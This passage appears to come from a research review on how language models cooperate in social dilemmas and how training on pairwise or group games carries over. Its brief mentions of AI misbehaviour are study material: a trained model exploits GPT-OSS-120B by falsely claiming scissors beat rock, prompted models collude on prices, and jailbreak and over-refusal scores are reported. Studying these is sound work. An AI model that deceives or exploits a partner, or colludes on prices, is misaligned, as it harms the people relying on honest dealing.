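The models also explained their decisions, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations into categories. Groups whose cooperation grew gave cooperative arguments much more often than groups whose cooperation declined, a difference of 63 percentage points. The declining groups more often mentioned free-riding or the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. They were right about the basic payoffs, since a contributor gets back only 0.23 of each token if all seven players join the same institution. In one cooperative explanation, Llama-3.3-70B planned to contribute everything to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension,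 my own payoff". At that rate of return, the plan works only if the other players reward contributors. Llama-3.3-70B did mention possible rewards, but some of the cooperation in non-reasoning models may still come from misreading the payoffs, as Burton-Chellew and West argue about people.

### Cooperating when it pays

A more favourable interpretation of these results is that reasoning models defect in one-shot games because they correctly identify the move with the highest payoff. A chat model that cooperates with everyone is easy to exploit. If this interpretation is right, reasoning models should cooperate when cooperation gives them a higher payoff.

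Tewolde and colleagues tested this by adding arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. They scaled payoffs so that 0 is what everyone gets if all defect and 1 is what everyone gets if all cooperate. Across the four games, the models averaged 0.07 in one-shot play and 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round. They averaged 0.70 when they could delegate their decisions to a mediator and 0.80 when they could sign binding contracts about payments.

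Reasoning made little difference in the repeated games. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without it. GPT-4o, the most cooperative model in the one-shot games, scored lowest at 0.50. When models explained their decisions, they mostly cited their own payoff, including when they cooperated.

The study also simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common. Cooperation almost disappeared in the one-shot games, but the score for repeated play rose to 0.99. This fits the more favourable interpretation, since selection for self-interest increased cooperation when the same players kept meeting.

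Repetition was much less effective when the players changed partners every round. The models scored only 0.32 when they could see what each new partner had done in the last three rounds, and 0.23 when they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, which is the opposite of what a player who relies on reputation should do.

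The prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game in *CoopEval* are unusually well matched because, by the method used earlier for calculating how much patience cooperation needs, cooperating is worthwhile in both if the chance of another round is at least 0.5. The models still did best in the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that it is simpler or appears more often in training text, while the public goods game requires a player to deal with several others at once. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the repeated public goods game.

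The favourable interpretation fits these newer models better than the older ones. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, o1-mini earned 39.8 tokens per round while Llama-3.3-70B earned 46.8, so o1-mini played badly if the goal was to maximise its own earnings.

### Longer histories

A player needs some record of past rounds to reciprocate, but a longer record can reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds. They used seven models that anyone can download and four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. The prompt told the models to aim for long-term rewards and said there was a 99% chance of another round. They varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80. The table gives cooperation rates for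 two of the games.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, 2 rounds visible | Prisoner's dilemma, 80 visible | Public goods, 2 visible | Public goods, 80 visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 100% | 74% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92% | 21% | 44% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 75% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100% | 100% | 83% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 85% | 75% | 50% |
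| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% |

Liu and colleagues call this decline the memory curse and find it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. It appears in all four games, but least often in the prisoner's dilemma, where only GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B showed it. Five of the seven models showed it in the public goods game. With two rounds visible, five models already cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, so training them to cooperate in pairs could hardly have raised their scores. Most of the models had more room to improve in the public goods game.

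A longer record is more likely to contain a defection. Suppose each player in a pair defects by accident in 2% of rounds. A record of two rounds contains at least one defection about 8% of the time, while a record of 80 rounds contains one 96% of the time. A model that reacts to any defection it can see will therefore almost always find a reason to retaliate in the longer record.

In a further test, the researchers kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. Cooperation in the trust game recovered substantially in all five models tested. The decline therefore comes mainly from the record's content, not the prompt's length. As the record grew, the models' written reasoning contained fewer words about trust and cooperation but about as many about risk and betrayal.

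Reasoning often reduced cooperation. In the game where it reduced Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation most, with 80 rounds visible, the model always cooperated when it answered directly but only 7% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, it still cooperated in every round when it reasoned first.

### Which stage of training causes the decline?

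In *COOPSHIFT*, some of the same researchers looked for the stage of training at which the memory curse appears (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026). They studied seven families of small models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. For each family, they compared the base model, which had only learned to predict text, with a version fine-tuned on examples of good answers and a version trained further on people's preferences or other rewards. Copies of each version played seven games for 200 rounds and could see either the last two or the last forty rounds.

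In the six games with two actions, the longer record lowered average cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after fine-tuning on examples, and 11 points after the final stage. At both later stages, the drop was larger than the base model's in six of the seven families. Most of the decline thus seems to arise during fine-tuning on examples, when developers first teach a model to follow instructions.

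The later versions also cooperated less overall. With forty rounds visible and a marginal return of 0.5, base models contributed 57% of the time in the public goods game, while the two later versions contributed 35% and 36% of the time. The study's version of the prisoner's dilemma is a three-player donation game in which each player can pay a cost to benefit the other two. When the total benefit was twice the cost, base models gave 53% of the time and the later versions 13% and 9%.

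These two settings have similar payoffs. In a three-player public goods game with a marginal return of 0.5, contributing one unit costs the giver 0.5 and brings the other two players 0.5 each, so the total benefit is also twice the cost. The comparison isn't exact, because the public goods figures average over other features of the game. But base models cooperated at nearly the same rate in both games, while the final versions cooperated four times as often in the public goods game. Later training may have made the models more sensitive to how a game is described.

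These findings complicate Li and Shirado's explanation that chat models cooperate so readily because training on human feedback rewards cooperative answers. In *COOPSHIFT*, further training lowered cooperation in all six two-action games when models could see a long record, although it raised cooperation in the traveler's dilemma. But a base model's higher cooperation isn't necessarily better. In the public goods and donation games, base models cooperated between 53% and 60% of the time at all the payoffs reported, much as a model would if it ignored the payoffs and chose almost at random. As contributing became more expensive in the public goods game, cooperation fell by about 10 points in the later versions and 3 points in the base models, which suggests that the later versions followed the incentives more closely.

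### Teaching a model to look ahead

Liu and colleagues also used fine-tuning in *The Memory Curse* to test whether thinking about the future protects cooperation. They collected written reasoning from the public goods game, kept the examples that focused on long-term consequences, and trained Mistral-7B to imitate them. They then tested the model in all four games with 80 past rounds visible. Its cooperation rate rose from 50% to 100% in the public goods game, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game, and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma.

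This is transfer from a group game to three two-player games. The games use different labels for the cooperative action, so the model can't have succeeded just by repeating a label from training. It may still have learned simply to cooperate, because although the researchers selected the training examples for their style of reasoning and not for the action, 98% of them ended in a cooperative choice. All four games also used similar instructions about long-term rewards and future rounds, which makes them more similar to one another than to an unrelated task.

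The training examples all came from the public goods game, so the experiment can't show whether examples from a prisoner's dilemma would have worked equally well. The model learned by imitating text, not by reinforcement learning. It cooperated almost perfectly in these tests, but it played only with copies of itself, so it's unclear whether it would stop cooperating with a partner who kept defecting.

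## How far does training language models on pairwise dilemmas carry over?

Language models trained on a prisoner's dilemma also play other two-player games differently. It is less clear what they have learned, because a moral principle and a habit such as always choosing the first action in the table would explain some of the results equally well. Other training methods have produced models that cooperate and resist exploitation, but only in the games they trained on. There is hardly any evidence on whether training in pairs affects behaviour in groups, and what exists is discouraging but weak.

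### One dilemma, four rewards

Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b-it on a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. They asked the model which action it would take to get the highest score, even when the training reward measured something else.

Separate copies of the model were trained on four different rewards. In the table, r is the model's payoff in the round and r′ is its partner's. The last two columns give the best action if only the current round counts.

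| Reward | Formula | Best after partner cooperated | Best after partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | r | Defect | Defect |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting after the partner cooperated, otherwise 0 | Cooperate | Either |
| Utilitarian | r + r′ | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Combined | r, minus 3 for defecting after the partner cooperated | Cooperate | Defect |

Deontological ethics judges an action by whether it follows the right rules, and utilitarian ethics by how much good it does overall.

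The combined reward favors tit-for-tat. Defecting always earns the model 1 extra point in the current round, but it brings a fine of 3 only if the partner has just cooperated.

Against a tit-for-tat partner, the models learned roughly the behavior predicted in the table. With the game reward, the model learned to defect almost always. With the deontological reward, it almost never defected against a cooperator, and it also cooperated more generally, which the reward didn't require. With the utilitarian reward, it reached mutual cooperation. With the combined reward, it cooperated about half the time across five runs and still avoided defecting against cooperators.

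The result for the game reward is surprising, because steady cooperation earns more than steady defection against tit-for-tat. Tennant and colleagues describe constant defection as a classic equilibrium against tit-for-tat, but with these payoffs, defecting is the better reply only if the chance of another round is below one in three. The model probably learned from each round's points separately, without linking a defection to the partner's retaliation in the next round. If so, training with a reciprocating partner never taught it that reciprocity earns more points, and any cooperation it learned came from the moral rewards.

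Tennant and colleagues also trained models against partners that moved at random, always cooperated or always defected, and trained pairs of models together. In these pairs, the utilitarian and combined rewards led to slightly more defection than they had against tit-for-tat.

Two further versions of the model trained on the game reward for the first 500 updates and on a moral reward for the next 500. They unlearned some of their selfishness, but by the end they cooperated less than models trained only on a moral reward. Tennant and colleagues report that in later tests these versions played much like those trained only on a moral reward, but elsewhere they report that the latter did better than all the others on both moral measures. Some effects of the selfish training may therefore have remained.

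### New games in the same format

The trained models then played five games against a partner that moved at random. Each of the five copies trained on a given reward played ten five-round matches of each game. The table gives the payoffs, with the model's first. The last two columns give the players' average combined payoff if the model always cooperates or always defects and the partner cooperates half the time.

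| Game | Both cooperate | Only the partner defects | Only the model defects | Both defect | Average total, cooperating | Average total, defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
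| Defective Coordination | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 1 | 4 |

Tennant and colleagues scored the models by moral regret, the gap between the highest moral reward available in a game and the reward the model got. The utilitarian model had the lowest utilitarian regret in most games, but it cooperated almost every time, whatever the payoffs or the partner's last move. This maximises the expected total in the first three games and makes no difference in the fourth. Only Defective Coordination can distinguish a model that has learned to maximise the total from one that has learned to pick the action that was called "cooperate" in training, and the utilitarian model did badly in that game.

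A model that always cooperates would fall short of the highest possible total by about 10% in Chicken, 17% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 31% in Stag Hunt, 50% in Bach or Stravinsky and 88% in Defective Coordination. Tennant and colleagues report the same pattern, with less regret in Chicken than in the training game (the Prisoner's Dilemma), more in the other three, and the most trouble in Defective Coordination. The differences between games therefore may not reflect how well the model understood each one.

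Tennant and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to favour cooperation because cooperation was always best in training, or that it may have been unable to take its partner's last move into account. In either case, the model carried over the habit of cooperating but not the goal of maximising total payoff.

The deontological model gives better evidence of transfer. It almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the five games, and it mostly defected after a defection. A fixed preference for one label can't produce that pattern, although copying the partner's last label would. The model also followed its norm in Defective Coordination, where the norm makes little sense because choosing "cooperate" after the partner has done so earns each player at most 1, when both could earn 4.

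### Did the models learn the labels?

Although the labels changed from "action1" and "action2" in training to "action3" and "action4" in the main tests, cooperation kept the lower number and still came first in the payoff table. Several further tests show why this matters:

- When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two training labels, the selfish model appeared highly moral and the moral models appeared worse. The selfish model was still choosing "action2", which now meant cooperate.
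- Changing the order of only the rows or only the columns in the payoff table made little difference. When both changed, the selfish model cooperated as often as it had previously defected, and more often than the moral models. It seems to have followed a position in the table.
- Describing the payoffs in sentences left the models' behaviour much the same. In a story about cleaning a shared flat, and in a prompt that only named the prisoner's dilemma, their choices moved closer to random but still leaned the way they had been trained.

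The flat-cleaning story is the most informative of these because its prompt contained no numerical payoffs. The remaining preference suggests that a little of the training carried over to an ordinary situation, but the options were still labelled "action3" and "action4", and cleaning had the lower number.

The same problem affects the three unrelated prompts mentioned in the first section. According to the main text, they use the labels from training, but in the appendix they use "action3" and "action4". Most models answered with one of the labels over 80% of the time when the prompt mentioned a game, and the deontological model usually chose "action3". Nothing in such a prompt makes "action3" cooperative. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply have learned to choose the lower number.

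The model's cooperativeness before training is also hard to judge, because it often gave neither permitted answer. Telling it to act as a deontologist or a utilitarian didn't help. The copies trained on the game reward are a more useful comparison, because they had the same prompts and number of updates as the moral copies. The two groups behaved very differently, so the reward clearly affected their behavior.

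*MoralReason* objects to the number of training steps as well as the similarity of the games. A model that sees nearly the same prompt thousands of times can memorise the response. The paper also objects that the training judged only the model's answers, which makes the reasons behind them hard to interpret. *MoralReason* instead rewards a small model for both its reasoning and its decision in written moral dilemmas. On dilemmas it hadn't seen, the model's alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarian ethics and 0.450 for deontological ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1. Written dilemmas vary more than payoff tables, though the dilemmas used here all came from one dataset and offered two choices each.

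### Reciprocity that withstands exploitation

A model that cooperates with everyone, like the utilitarian one, is an easy target. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, looked for a training method that would make models cooperate without leaving them open to exploitation. They used three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds:

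- The first is a prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, and with the actions labelled A and B.
- In the second, the players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players know all the values. Each names the amounts it wants, and if they ask for too much, they get shares in proportion to their requests.
- In the third, Trust-and-Split, they divide ten coins. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand but 1 each to the other. The players exchange messages before making their requests. They do best over time by telling the truth and letting the winner take every coin.

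Piche and colleagues first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with a standard method, in which each player learns to maximise its own payoff. Every model became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models started out partly cooperative and gradually defected more. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands honestly but still asked for all the coins.

The remedy was Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method like those in the section on small agents. An action's advantage is how much better a player does after it than in comparable games. Write A for the model's advantage and B for its partner's. The credit that the model's action in round t receives is

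A_t + β × γ × B_t × (γA_{t−1} + γ²A_{t−2} + …)

where β sets the strength of the extra term and γ, which is below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. The bracket is positive if things have been going well for the model and negative if they have been going badly. The method therefore reinforces actions that help the partner after good rounds, and actions that hurt the partner after bad ones.

For example, suppose β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values used for the prisoner's dilemma, and an action has an advantage of 0.5 for the model and −3 for its partner. If the model's only earlier round had an advantage of −2, the action's credit is 0.5 + 2.43 = 2.93, so the model learns to retaliate. If the earlier advantage was +2, the credit is 0.5 − 2.43 = −1.93, so the model learns not to attack a partner who has treated it well. The model needs the partner's payoffs only during training.

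The model also played half its training games against earlier versions of itself. Without these opponents, it became greedy in the game with hats, books and balls, and without the extra term in the formula, it became greedy in all three games.

They trained eight copies of Qwen-2.5-7B this way. In the prisoner's dilemma, the copies cooperated with one another and with unconditional cooperators, and lost only the first round to defectors. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split, where the unconditional cooperators are models trained on the players' total payoff and the greedy players are models trained on their own payoff.

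| First player | Second player | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Models trained on total reward do best with one another but are the easiest to exploit. Models trained with Advantage Alignment achieve less joint gain but are harder to exploit. They also took more than half when they met an unconditional cooperator, which is sensible for a self-interested player but hard to call a cooperative disposition.

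A stricter test of exploitability is to train a new model to beat a fixed opponent. Piche and colleagues trained one against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the new model was exploiting the much larger one, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano had the same result. When the opponent was a fixed Advantage Alignment model, the new model learned to cooperate because it could not earn more any other way.

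That last result differs from Tennant and colleagues', whose selfish model also trained on its own payoff against a reciprocating partner but learned to defect. The most likely reason is that Piche and colleagues also counted the payoffs from later rounds in the reward for each action. A model can learn to cooperate from a reciprocating partner only if its reward includes the effect of the partner's response.

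The method isn't yet reliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight copies became greedy, which lowers the averages in the table. If those two earned 27.5 when playing their own kind, the other six averaged about 46. All three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down into malformed output, although the researchers hadn't adjusted the settings for it. They tested each model only in the game it had trained on, so their evidence covers new partners, including partners that learn, but not whether a model that reciprocates when splitting coins would do so in any other game.

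### Learning from worked solutions

Instead of rewarding a model for its play, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, had GPT-4o imitate solutions worked out in advance. All 400 training examples for each version came from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. They calculated the best strategy from the formula

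value = (1 − κ) × (expected payoff) + κ × (payoff if the other player used the same strategy)

The rational version has κ = 0 and maximizes only its expected payoff. The moral version has κ = 0.5, which gives equal weight to its expected payoff and to what would happen if everyone acted the same way, a consideration inspired by Immanuel Kant. For both, the researchers assumed that other players cooperate as often as people did in an earlier experiment.

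One example has payoffs of 90, 81, 38 and 34. The rational player always defects when it moves second, since 90 beats 81 and 38 beats 34. When it moves first, it cooperates, because it expects 47.16 from cooperating and 43.72 from defecting. The model learned to write out this calculation as well as the answer.

The researchers then tested both versions on the training game with new payoffs, and on one-shot trust and ultimatum games. The table compares the two versions with the original GPT-4o and with people in the earlier experiment.

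| Decision | People | GPT-4o | Rational version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate as first mover | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trust game: invest | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: return some of the money | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
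| Ultimatum game: offer an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum game: accept an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

In the training game, the two versions differ most in how they respond to cooperation, as they should. But even here the rational version mistakenly always cooperated as first mover, although its own stated beliefs often made defection better. With payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, defecting would earn about 50 points under those beliefs and cooperating 27.5. Lu and colleagues suspect that they included too many examples in which cooperating first was the right answer.

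The trust and ultimatum games are a better test of whether the models learned the formula. A purely self-interested player never returns money in the trust game, but the rational version did so 55% of the time. It returned money in 77% of cases when keeping everything paid 90 and in only 33% when keeping everything paid 80, the opposite of what one would expect from a self-interested player.

Under the formula, both versions should accept every offer in the ultimatum game, since even the worst one pays 15 and a rejection pays 10. The original GPT-4o accepted 92% of unequal offers, but the fine-tuned versions accepted about half, and almost none of the worst ones. Fine-tuning on a pairwise dilemma changed how the model played other pairwise games, but in this one it moved the model further from the preferences it was meant to learn.

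Lu and colleagues also tested both versions outside these games, on dilemmas about self-driving cars. Both approved of cars that save the most lives. The rational version was less willing to buy such a car when its own family would be the passengers, while the moral version's answers stayed the same.

In a simulated market with two sellers, the researchers compared the models' prices with the competitive level, at which neither seller gains by changing its price alone. When the prompt encouraged collusion, all the models priced above that level, with GPT-4o the highest and the moral version the lowest. When the prompt encouraged competition, the moral version priced well below the competitive level. Lower prices are good for customers, but they are hard to derive from the training formula, because a seller who asks what would happen if both sellers charged the same price should be drawn towards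 the monopoly price. The moral version may have learned a general idea of behaving well, which would be broader transfer than the researchers designed.

The tests furthest from the training game were four standard safety benchmarks. Lu and colleagues report that fine-tuning made the model much better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training. It also improved the model's accuracy on questions that test for social bias and made it less likely to refuse harmless requests. Factual accuracy hardly changed. *Pedagogical Games* claims that training in pairs didn't reduce harm in unrelated tasks, but in these tests training on a pairwise game improved safety scores.

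The main text reports these results for "the fine-tuned model" without separating the rational version from the moral one. If both improved, the moral content of the training can't be the reason. Practice in careful step-by-step reasoning might improve the scores by itself. Testing a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on worked problems with no social content would help settle this.

### From pairs to groups

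None of the fine-tuned models described so far played in a group. A model that always cooperates can still contribute to a public goods game without learning anything new, and a reward for total payoff works for any number of players. It is less clear how to apply the rule against defecting on a cooperator, because a group can contain both cooperators and defectors.

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tried to move models from two-player to group games in stages. Four models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) played three rounds each of a two-player prisoner's dilemma, a four-player version and a public goods game. They then played ten rounds of a public goods game with 20 tokens a round and a multiplier of 1.6, where players could spend one token to remove three from another player.

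After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record of play and wrote a strategic lesson, which the researchers added to the prompts for later stages. They call this curriculum learning, but the models' parameters never changed, so it wasn't training in the sense used here. The table shows average earnings in the final game, with about 30 groups in each condition.

| Preparation | Tokens per player |
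|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| Public goods game only | 199.0 |
| All three games, in random order | 182.0 |
| All three games, from simple to complex | 153.6 |

The full sequence lowered earnings by 27.4%. Players in a group that never contributed or punished would each end with 200 tokens. After the full sequence, players ended with less than that because they destroyed more through punishment than they gained from contributing. The small drop after practice on the public goods game alone is only slightly larger than its standard error. Earnings fell further when the practice also included the two kinds of prisoner's dilemma.

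The lessons probably caused this apparent harmful transfer from the dilemmas to a group game. When Madmoun and Lahlou kept the sequence and replaced the lessons with general advice such as considering the options carefully, players earned 251.1 tokens. The paper lists a cooperation rate of 0% next to this figure, which can't mean that nobody contributed, because players must have given at least 8.5 tokens a round on average to earn that much. Signs of what the researchers call learned pessimism appeared in 62% of the models' explanations with the original lessons and in under 5% with the general advice.

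The pessimism in the lessons was reasonable for the original dilemma, because a self-interested player has good reason to defect when both players know the game will last three rounds. The models then applied these lessons to a longer game with punishment, where cooperation had a better chance. DeepSeek-V3's stated reason for defecting from the first round, for instance, was the four-player dilemma.

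Groups with the general advice also earned 39 tokens more than groups with no preparation. Apparently only the added text carried over between stages, so a few bland sentences alone may have produced that difference. Results this sensitive to wording are weak evidence of what fine-tuning on the same games would do. Madmoun and Lahlou acknowledge that they didn't test fine-tuning, lessons written by people, or a sequence that begins with games where cooperation succeeds.

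The only direct report on training is a funding proposal posted in mid-2026 on the crowdfunding site Manifund by Yves, a researcher who gives only a first name there, to continue work on cooperative language models. The project uses reinforcement learning on social dilemmas with rewards based on moral principles, much as Tennant and colleagues did. Its main test is a simulation in which many agents share a limited resource. According to the proposal, transfer from the current two-player setup to complex games with many players "hasn't worked yet."

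This is an unpublished self-report that gives no figures and doesn't describe the failed tests. An applicant has little obvious reason to invent a failure, but the proposal isn't always careful. For example, it states that Tennant and colleagues used a single fixed opponent, when they used several.

Even if the report is accurate, the number of players may not be why transfer failed. The models trained on single decisions, while the resource game requires restraint over many rounds. Yves plans to add multi-round training and a wider mix of games and opponents. If transfer then succeeds, it will matter which change was responsible, because a model trained only on pairs might also succeed once it learns to consider later rounds.

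## How far does training language models on group games carry over?

Only one study directly compares training language models on group games with training them on pairwise games, and its result favours group games. Its abstract gives too little detail to judge how strong that result is. Other researchers have trained language models to argue for cooperation in a team, to share a team's reward, or to pay a cost for a partner's benefit. Some of what these models learned carried over to new settings. However, none of this work separates the effect of training on a group game from that of training on a pairwise one.

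### The direct comparison

The models in *Pedagogical Games*, like those of Tennant and colleagues, trained on explicit moral rewards. The games consisted only of numbers and the prompts contained no moral language, so the models can't have picked up ethical phrases in training and repeated them later. The test environments were interactive, and their content was unrelated to the games. This gap between training and testing is the largest of the four transfer distances described in the first section.

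Apart from the kind of game, the reduction in harmful actions depended on whether the complexity of the environment matched the model's capability.

The "up to 35%" figure is the best case, and the abstract gives no average. If it is a relative reduction, it could mean a fall from 20 harmful actions per hundred to 13. The best of many results is also likely to look good by chance. If a study measured 12 combinations of model, game and test, each with a standard error of 10 percentage points, and training had no effect in any of them, the largest apparent reduction would still average about 16 points.

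The abstract doesn't name the models or the test environments, or give the group size, the reward formula or the number of training runs. These details matter for different reasons:

- A public goods game with two players can be identical to a prisoner's dilemma, so the comparison means little without the group size.
- Under a reward for total payoff, a model gets full marks in any public goods game by always giving everything. Other rewards demand more.
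- Runs of the same training method can end very differently, as they did for Piche and colleagues.

A failure to find a significant effect after pairwise training is also hard to interpret. Suppose training on groups lowers harm by 20 points and training on pairs lowers it by 8, each with a standard error of 8. Only the first result is statistically significant. But the difference between them is 12 points with a standard error of about 11, so the experiment would give little evidence that one game works better than the other.

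The condition about complexity has a similar problem, because once researchers know which combinations of model and environment worked, they can describe those as the well-matched ones. The condition is much more convincing if they measured complexity and capability beforehand and predicted where the effect would appear. It could also overlap with the condition about the kind of game, since a pairwise game may be too easy for some of the models.

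A model's count of harmful actions can also fall if training makes it refuse more tasks or produce more unusable answers, even though its willingness to cooperate hasn't changed. To rule this out, one would want to know how many tasks the model completed and how a copy trained on the same game for its own payoff behaved.

The nearest support from elsewhere is Liu and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B, but it too lacked a matching copy trained on pairs.

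### Teams that argue before they vote

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to persuade its teammates to cooperate. They used the Red-Black Game, in which two teams of five play ten rounds. In each round, team members take turns recommending a move and giving reasons, then decide by majority vote whether to play Black (cooperate) or Red (defect). If both teams cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other loses 6. Points count triple in round 5, fivefold in round 8 and tenfold in round 10.

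This game is a two-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player is a team. Its payoffs of 6, 3, −3 and −6 are Tennant and colleagues' payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 multiplied by 3, minus 6, so the two studies used strategically the same game apart from the extra weight on three rounds. Members cannot free-ride on their teammates because the points go to the team as a whole, and a member who wants to cooperate has to win a vote.

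The researchers first compared seven models to find a teacher model. Two teams that cooperate throughout earn 150 points between them. Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averaged 127, while Qwen3-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba, averaged 25. The researchers then simulated 10,000 games in which Kimi-K2 faced nine kinds of opponent. They prompted it to respond to earlier arguments, appeal to the collective good, and stay cooperative even after the other team exploited it.

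Qwen3-14B learned to imitate only those examples in which Kimi-K2 cooperated and defended that choice on principle. Examples that argued for retaliation or considered only the outcome were discarded. Unlike in *Pedagogical Games*, the model learned from text instead of from a reward, and the text was full of moral content because the training games came with stories about matters such as climate policy and sharing vaccines.

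Hsing and colleagues call the trained model a seed. They tested it on three descriptions of the game that it hadn't seen: an abstract version, a trade war, and a dispute over access to computer chips. Teams of five unmodified Qwen3-14B agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one of them with a seed raised this to 62.2%.

Gemini-3.1-Pro, a much more capable Google model, had more influence than the seed when its prompt told it to promote cooperation, but less with an ordinary prompt. Kimi-K2 had less influence than its own student model even when told to promote cooperation.

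To test whether the seeds' arguments mattered, the researchers ran a version in which seeds could announce their votes but not give reasons. The last row shows the two teams' total points in that version.

| In a team of five | One seed | Two seeds | Three seeds | Four seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation when seeds argue | 62% | 82% | 89% | 98% |
| Cooperation when seeds only announce a vote | 38% | 44% | 50% | 50% |
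| Total points when seeds only announce a vote | −31 | −13 | 0 | 0 |

Hsing and colleagues conclude that cooperation spreads through persuasion. The results for three and four seeds complicate this, because three seeds are a majority and their team would cooperate in every round if they always voted to. A rate of 50% suggests that the seeds themselves often voted to defect, though it could also be the average of one team that always cooperated and another that always defected, which would produce the same total of zero. Perhaps the seeds cooperate partly because they write out the case for it first, so silencing them changed their own votes as well as their teammates'.

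The votes of the unmodified teammates are better evidence of persuasion. With one seed in the team, they switched from defection to cooperation 61 times after hearing its arguments and from cooperation to defection 28 times. With four seeds, the one remaining teammate switched to cooperation 37 times and never switched to defection.

Talking can also raise cooperation without any training. Madmoun and Lahlou let four unmodified models exchange a single word before a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best choice if everyone else cooperates. Cooperation rose from 0% to 48.3%. Players in a stag hunt only need to reassure one another, whereas a speaker in the Red-Black Game has to persuade others to give up what they would gain by defecting. The unmodified Red-Black teams defected about three quarters of the time, even though they could talk as much as they liked.

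The seeds also influenced models from other companies. The next table averages the three new descriptions of the game, with five runs of each.

| Teammates | No seed | One seed | Three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B (Meta) | 65% | 92% | 98% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B (Mistral) | 41% | 66% | 95% |

Cooperation rates and total points would not show that a seed's advice is easy to exploit. The researchers removed retaliation from the training examples, so a seed has learned to recommend cooperation whatever the other team does. The round weights add up to 25, so a team that always cooperates against one that always defects ends with −150 points, compared with −75 if it also defects. Yet its cooperation raises collective welfare, measured as the two teams' total, from −150 to 0, because the exploiter gains more than the victim loses.

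### From team votes to trading

The seeds then went into Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents move around a grid collecting sugar and spice. Every agent needs both to survive, but half use up sugar quickly and the other half use up spice quickly, so they have good reason to trade. When two agents meet, they talk, agree on a trade, and then each decide whether to deliver what they promised. The last step works like a prisoner's dilemma, since an agent can take the other's goods and keep its own.

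Hsing and colleagues compared 100 trained agents with 100 unmodified ones and gave both populations a prompt that told them to behave as exploiters.

| Outcome | Trained | Unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters that ended in a completed trade | 91.5% | 21.6% |
| Deaths from old age instead of starvation | 85% | 13% |
| Average lifespan, in time steps | 72.4 | 44.3 |
| Average wealth at death | 144.6 | 47.5 |
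| Change in moral leaning, on a scale from −1 to 1 | +0.046 | +0.002 |

The agents' training carried over to a very different environment. They had learned from public debates about a repeated yes-or-no choice, and now had to negotiate privately over quantities.

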